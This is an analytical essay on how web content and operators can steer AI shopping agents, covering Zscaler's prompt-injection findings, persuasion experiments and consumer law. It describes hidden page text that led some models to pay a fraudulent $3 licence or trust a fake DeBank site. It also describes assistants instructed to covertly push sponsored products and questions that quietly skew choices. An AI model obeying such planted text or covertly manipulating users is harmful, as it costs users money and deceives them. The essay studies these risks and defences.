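Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two fraudulent campaigns that the security company found in 2026. In the first, fraudsters used a website that posed as documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. They hid text in the site telling agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. They also targeted people, who saw a demand for payment when they opened the site. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each connected to a similar website.

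Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, since a few dollars would fit within an agent's spending limit and wouldn't trigger a fraud alert. A charge that small might also get past a human check, because a developer asked by her agent to approve $3 for a software licence has little reason to look closely.

Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and ran it on the site with 26 models. The agent had no spending limit, because Zscaler wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama 3 models paid, and the other 22 did not. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it tested each model, so a model that didn't pay might do so on another attempt.

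The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text presented the fake site as the official one. Zscaler gave the same 26 models the page and asked which addresses they would trust for DeBank. None of them accepted the fake when they were also given the genuine site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page.

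Having a genuine page for comparison was therefore enough to protect every model in this test. The question also helped, because it included an instruction to check whom to trust. An agent with another task, such as looking up a balance, would have to think of checking without being told. People are in much the same position when they click the first search result instead of typing an address they know.

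Zscaler says its tests show "measurable real-world impact", but it ran them in a sandbox with no real money. The fraudsters' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the website requested, so there is no sign that an agent made them. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) still states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's own article, which ends with its product's detection name for the threat, documents no victim.

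Unit 42 also sells protection, and it describes planted instructions as "actively weaponized". Its main example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which it first reported in December 2025. The page contained hidden text meant to make an AI ad checker approve the ad. Unit 42 calls this the first reported case of its kind, and says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker. It grades attacks by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can seldom see which ones worked. An attempt to destroy data can therefore receive the top grade, "critical", even if no agent has obeyed it.

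Unit 42 contrasts its findings with earlier cases that did less damage, including hidden text in CVs that asks AI screening systems to favour the candidate. It also links to a July 2025 *Guardian* article, which reported that scientists had hidden text in their papers to get positive peer reviews from AI. The hidden text can only affect a review if the reviewer gives the paper to a model, because she wouldn't see it when reading the paper herself. The journal's editor may then mistake the model's review for the reviewer's own judgement.

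## What reaches the person the agent acts for

How much a page's influence on an agent affects the user depends on how much of the decision she has delegated. If the agent buys on its own, a badge on the page that changes its choice also changes what she receives. If it just recommends, the page affects what she buys only if the agent's recommendation persuades her.

Let R be the probability that the agent recommends a certain kettle, a₁ the probability that the user buys that kettle if the agent recommends it, and a₀ the probability that she buys it anyway if the agent doesn't. Then

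P(user buys) = R × a₁ + (1 − R) × a₀.

Suppose a badge raises R from 40% to 55%, and the user buys the kettle 60% of the time with a recommendation (a₁) and 10% of the time without one (a₀). The badge then raises her chance of buying it by 7.5 percentage points (15 × 0.5), half its effect on the agent. If the agent buys on its own, a₁ is 1 and a₀ is 0, so the badge raises the chance of a purchase by the full 15 points.

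This assumes that the badge affects the user only by changing which kettle the agent recommends. But an agent that has read "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may repeat the claim to her. That could raise a₁ as well, since she may be less wary of a sales claim when it comes from her own assistant.

### When the operator tells the assistant to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far an assistant can sway its user. In the experiments, the operator steered the assistant through its instructions, and no third-party page was involved. The results therefore bear on the second step, from model to person, but not on the first, from page to model.

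The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored" and didn't tell most participants.

One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and retrieved five books at a time, one of them sponsored. For the first of these groups, the assistant listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the second, it had instructions to persuade the user to choose the sponsored book. The third group got the same persuasion, but with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels. For the fourth, the assistant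 had instructions both to persuade the user and to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any steering | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in that share after learning the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
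| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| The same, told to hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Replacing the search page with a chat made no clear difference, but the instruction to sell did. The five models did not differ reliably in how well they carried out that instruction.

The share of buyers who chose a sponsored book was nearly three times as high with the models' sales talk as with search, but the search baseline was unusually low. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so random choice would give 20%, and top placement on the search page barely raised the share above that. The ratio would be smaller in a shop where buyers take the first result more often. The experiment also had no human salesperson, so it can't show whether the models sell better than people do.

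The models seldom contradicted the catalogue. They praised the sponsored books, linked them to the user's tastes and wrote about 67 more words on each. They also added warnings about the other books or made them sound dull. Users chose sponsored books most reliably when the model criticised or neglected the alternatives. This correlation may not be causal, because the models adapted their tactics to each user.

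An agent misled by a page doesn't exactly match any of these versions. If it accepts a false noise figure, it will sincerely recommend the loud kettle. That goes further than listing the kettle first, but the agent isn't setting out to sell it. An agent that follows a planted instruction to promote the kettle is closer to the sales versions.

### Whether the user notices

Fewer than a quarter of the people who got the undisclosed sales talk reported any steering. That share overstates how many detected it, because 11.7% of the search group also reported steering, and their guesses about which books the system had favoured were barely better than chance. When the assistant hid its purpose, reports of steering were not reliably more common than with search. The people who noticed open sales talk usually identified the right books.

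Warnings and labels raised the share of people who reported steering to only 39.9%, although everyone in that group had been told about it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't treat the chatbot's arguments as advertising. Some may also have felt that a disclosed promotion isn't bias.

Labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but this doesn't rule out a useful effect. The estimated reduction was 5.7 percentage points, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The group that saw labels also took part in a separate experiment, about two weeks after the group that didn't.

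The study measured satisfaction minutes after the choice. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and the share who kept it did not differ reliably between versions. Chat users rated the overall experience somewhat higher than search users did (4.0 to 4.2 out of 5, against 3.8), but they were no more confident that the book suited them.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced "genuine conviction". The evidence for this is thin. Nearly two-thirds of all participants gave up their book for a dollar, though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so most people hardly wanted the book they had chosen, whichever version of the experiment they were in. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as suitable as the others on offer. Steering a reader from one suitable novel to another does her little harm. The study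 did not test what happens when a seller pays for promotion because her kettle is too loud to sell without it.

After the dollar choice, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the group where the assistant had openly promoted books without disclosing the sponsorship, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and five others switched from the dollar to the book. This was close to an ideal confirmation request, since it concerned a single product and came with a full explanation of the steering, yet most people stood by their choice. They could not pick a different book, though, so the figures don't show how many would have preferred one the assistant had talked down.

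Ordinary confirmation requests give the user much less information. They don't show that the agent passed over a quieter kettle, and she would have to repeat some of the search she had delegated to find out. The experiment can't show how often people repeat a search this way, because Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere.

In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, lists over-reliance among the risks of delegation. It warns that people who defer to an agent may lose the ability to spot its mistakes over time. This is a forecast, without data on how users behave.

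Even a user who reads the whole conversation may find nothing wrong with it. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested assistants that steer a user's choice through the question they ask. In one example, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is better on a feature the assistant never mentions. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the unmentioned feature truthfully answers "comfort" and gets the more comfortable pair, which seems to fit that answer even though the other pair would have suited the shopper better.

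In 40 test cases with simulated shoppers, questions of this kind raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. An AI judge rated all 20 conversations it checked as consistent, meaning that the recommendation followed from what the shopper had said, even though five had left the shopper noticeably worse off. The same judge also found in all 20 that the assistant hadn't asked about the real trade-off, so checking for omissions can work.

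Li had to order the assistant to leave out the rival product's strength, because just telling it that the platform profited from one product changed no choices. The test used one simple template for every product and had no human participants, so it shows that this kind of steering is possible and hard to see, but not that shopping assistants do it.

### An agent that compares well, and one that compares badly

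An agent can pass influence on to the user, but it could also protect the user from it, because people make fairly predictable mistakes when comparing products and an agent might not.

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model this mathematically. In their model, a shopper compares two products on price and quality, and gives too little weight to whichever differs proportionally less. Suppose a good kettle is worth £80 to her and costs £50, while a plainer one is worth £64 and costs £36. The good kettle would leave her £30 better off and the plain one £28. But the prices differ proportionally more than the qualities, so she gives quality too little weight. If she counts only 70% of it, she buys the plain kettle, because it seems worth £44.80, or £8.80 more than it costs, while the good one seems worth £56, or only £6 more than it costs.

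An assistant that gives her a shortlist of two products doesn't solve this problem, because she still has to compare them. In the model, some shoppers end up worse off than without AI, even though the shortlist includes their best option and its price has fallen, because the other product tempts them into a worse purchase. An agent that picks one product and asks her to approve it leaves her nothing to compare, so at any given set of prices nobody loses by delegating.

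Sellers then change their prices, because shoppers who undervalue quality force them to compete harder on price, and agents that value quality fully remove that extra pressure. Suppose three products have qualities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, a shop stocks the best two, and shoppers give quality 70% of its full weight. By the model's formulas, delegation raises the prices of those two products by 39% and 27%. It also lets shoppers buy the third product, but their total benefit still falls by about 3%. In other markets shoppers gain. For example, if the shop stocks the best and worst products, delegation helps shoppers overall when the middle product, which the agent can now find, is good enough.

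The protection depends on idealized assumptions about the agent. Guo and colleagues assume that it knows exactly how much the user will pay for quality, and that it ranks products by price and quality alone. They also assume that the user approves or rejects its choice without any distortion of her own. The mock-shop experiments contradict the assumption about ranking, since agents there also responded to position and badges.

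Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, assumes a far worse agent. His simulation has six sellers, a platform that ranks their products, and an agent that buys for consumers. No language model takes part. A formula stands in for the agent and scores each product as

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses,

with bonuses for a high position, a badge, embellished wording and a decoy placed nearby. The agent is likelier to buy a product with a higher score. Over 20,000 rounds, the sellers learn by trial and error how much to bid for prominence and how far to embellish their descriptions. The platform learns how much weight to give those bids in its ranking.

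Consumers' surplus, the quality of what they got minus its price, ended 37.1% lower when both the platform and the sellers learned than in a shop that ranked by quality and had honest sellers. When only the platform learned, surplus fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because better sellers had more to spend on promoting themselves. These two effects add up to a 17.4% loss, about half the loss when both learned.

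Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because a platform and its sellers aren't rivals (vertical) and never communicate (tacit). The platform gained modestly, but the sellers' profits fell. Embellished descriptions hurt consumers only when the platform ranked purely by bids, and helped them when bids counted for two-thirds of the ranking or less.

These results depend heavily on how little weight the simulated agent gives to quality. The best product scores only about 0.05 higher than the worst on quality and price combined, whereas first place adds 1.30 and a badge adds 1.20. Without any bonuses, the agent would choose almost at random, and the published settings would leave consumers with a surplus of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they had after the supposed exploitation. Customers of the honest shop in the comparison got 0.303, mainly because the agent followed the shop's ranking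 and endorsements.

The simulation is therefore better evidence for the narrower claim that a user whose agent can't judge products depends on whoever orders the list. Real agents are less limited than the simulated one. Agents in the ACES mock shop, from which Affonso took his position bonus, responded to ratings and price as well as position, and other experiments found much smaller position effects.

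He also simulated some human oversight. When consumers overrode half of the agent's recommendations, the loss shrank from 37.1% to 15.1%.

Sellers in Guo and colleagues' model can change prices but can't manipulate the agent, while the reverse is true in Affonso's model. A real seller could do both, perhaps using a badge to make the agent favor a product and then charging more for it.

### Who has been misled?

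Consumer law protects people from misleading sellers. If only an agent read the misleading text, it isn't obvious that the seller has misled anyone.

The easiest case is the false claim that a loud kettle makes 60 decibels of noise. If the agent repeats the figure and the user buys the kettle, the seller's lie has reached her through the agent. The hidden line instructing agents to recommend the kettle is a harder case. If the agent obeys but shows her the right price and a true description, she has read no false statement by the seller, yet she wouldn't have bought the kettle without the hidden line. The recommendation itself arguably misled her, because she took it to be the result of a comparison, but it was made by the agent, not the seller.

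In the UK, the rules in force come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The CMA judges a practice by its effect on consumers' decisions, whatever technology produced it, and has already acted against misleading designs such as false urgency claims. By that standard, hidden text that changes what a user buys seems a proper target. The CMA explicitly says that an agent steering or misleading consumers against their economic interests is likely to be unlawful.

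The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) treats a business as responsible for its agent just as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. In one example, an agent asks customers what they want and finds the cheapest matching deals. The business must make sure the results are accurate, and disclose how it ranks them, how much of the market it searched and any links it has with suppliers. If the agent keeps recommending deals that don't match, the business must fix the problem quickly.

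An operator that secretly told its assistant to push sponsored books would plainly breach this. But none of the guidance's four worked examples involves an agent misled by an outsider's web page. The duty to monitor and repair would presumably still apply, but how much a provider must do to prevent the first mistake is less clear. The guidance also isn't legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The CMA reports that on 30 October 2026 it and the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

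European Union law has a similar difficulty. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or otherwise deceives the average consumer, and is likely to make the consumer buy something they would not otherwise have bought. The false decibel figure could meet the first condition even if only an agent read it. A hidden instruction may contain nothing false, so a regulator would have to show that it deceived a consumer who never saw it. The directive's general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' behaviour might fit better.

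In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Deception again depends on whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, even if no one was misled. The unfairness test suits hidden instructions better because users can't reasonably avoid text they can't see, but the FTC would still have to prove the injury.

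The FTC also has a 2015 policy statement on advertisements whose format disguises the fact that they are advertising. It fits an assistant that passes off paid promotion as advice, but not one that a third party's web page has fooled. In 2025, the FTC ordered companies that offer AI companions to report on their advertising, safety and data handling, as part of an inquiry that creates no new duties for sellers.

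Salvi and colleagues and Affonso discuss measures written specifically for agents, all of which are proposals. Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping recommendations separate from commercial aims, having outsiders audit an assistant's instructions, and restricting the sales techniques it may use, all of which apply to the operator. Affonso would make platforms liable for designs that exploit agents and require shopping agents to pass tests of resistance to bias.

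He also proposes a duty to disclose when an agent encounters something different from what a person would see. This proposal is the most relevant to the hidden line on the kettle page, because the user can't complain about text she doesn't know exists. But a notice on her screen might have no more effect than the "Sponsored" labels did. A stored copy of the page as the agent received it would be more useful, because she or a regulator could compare it with the page that people see.
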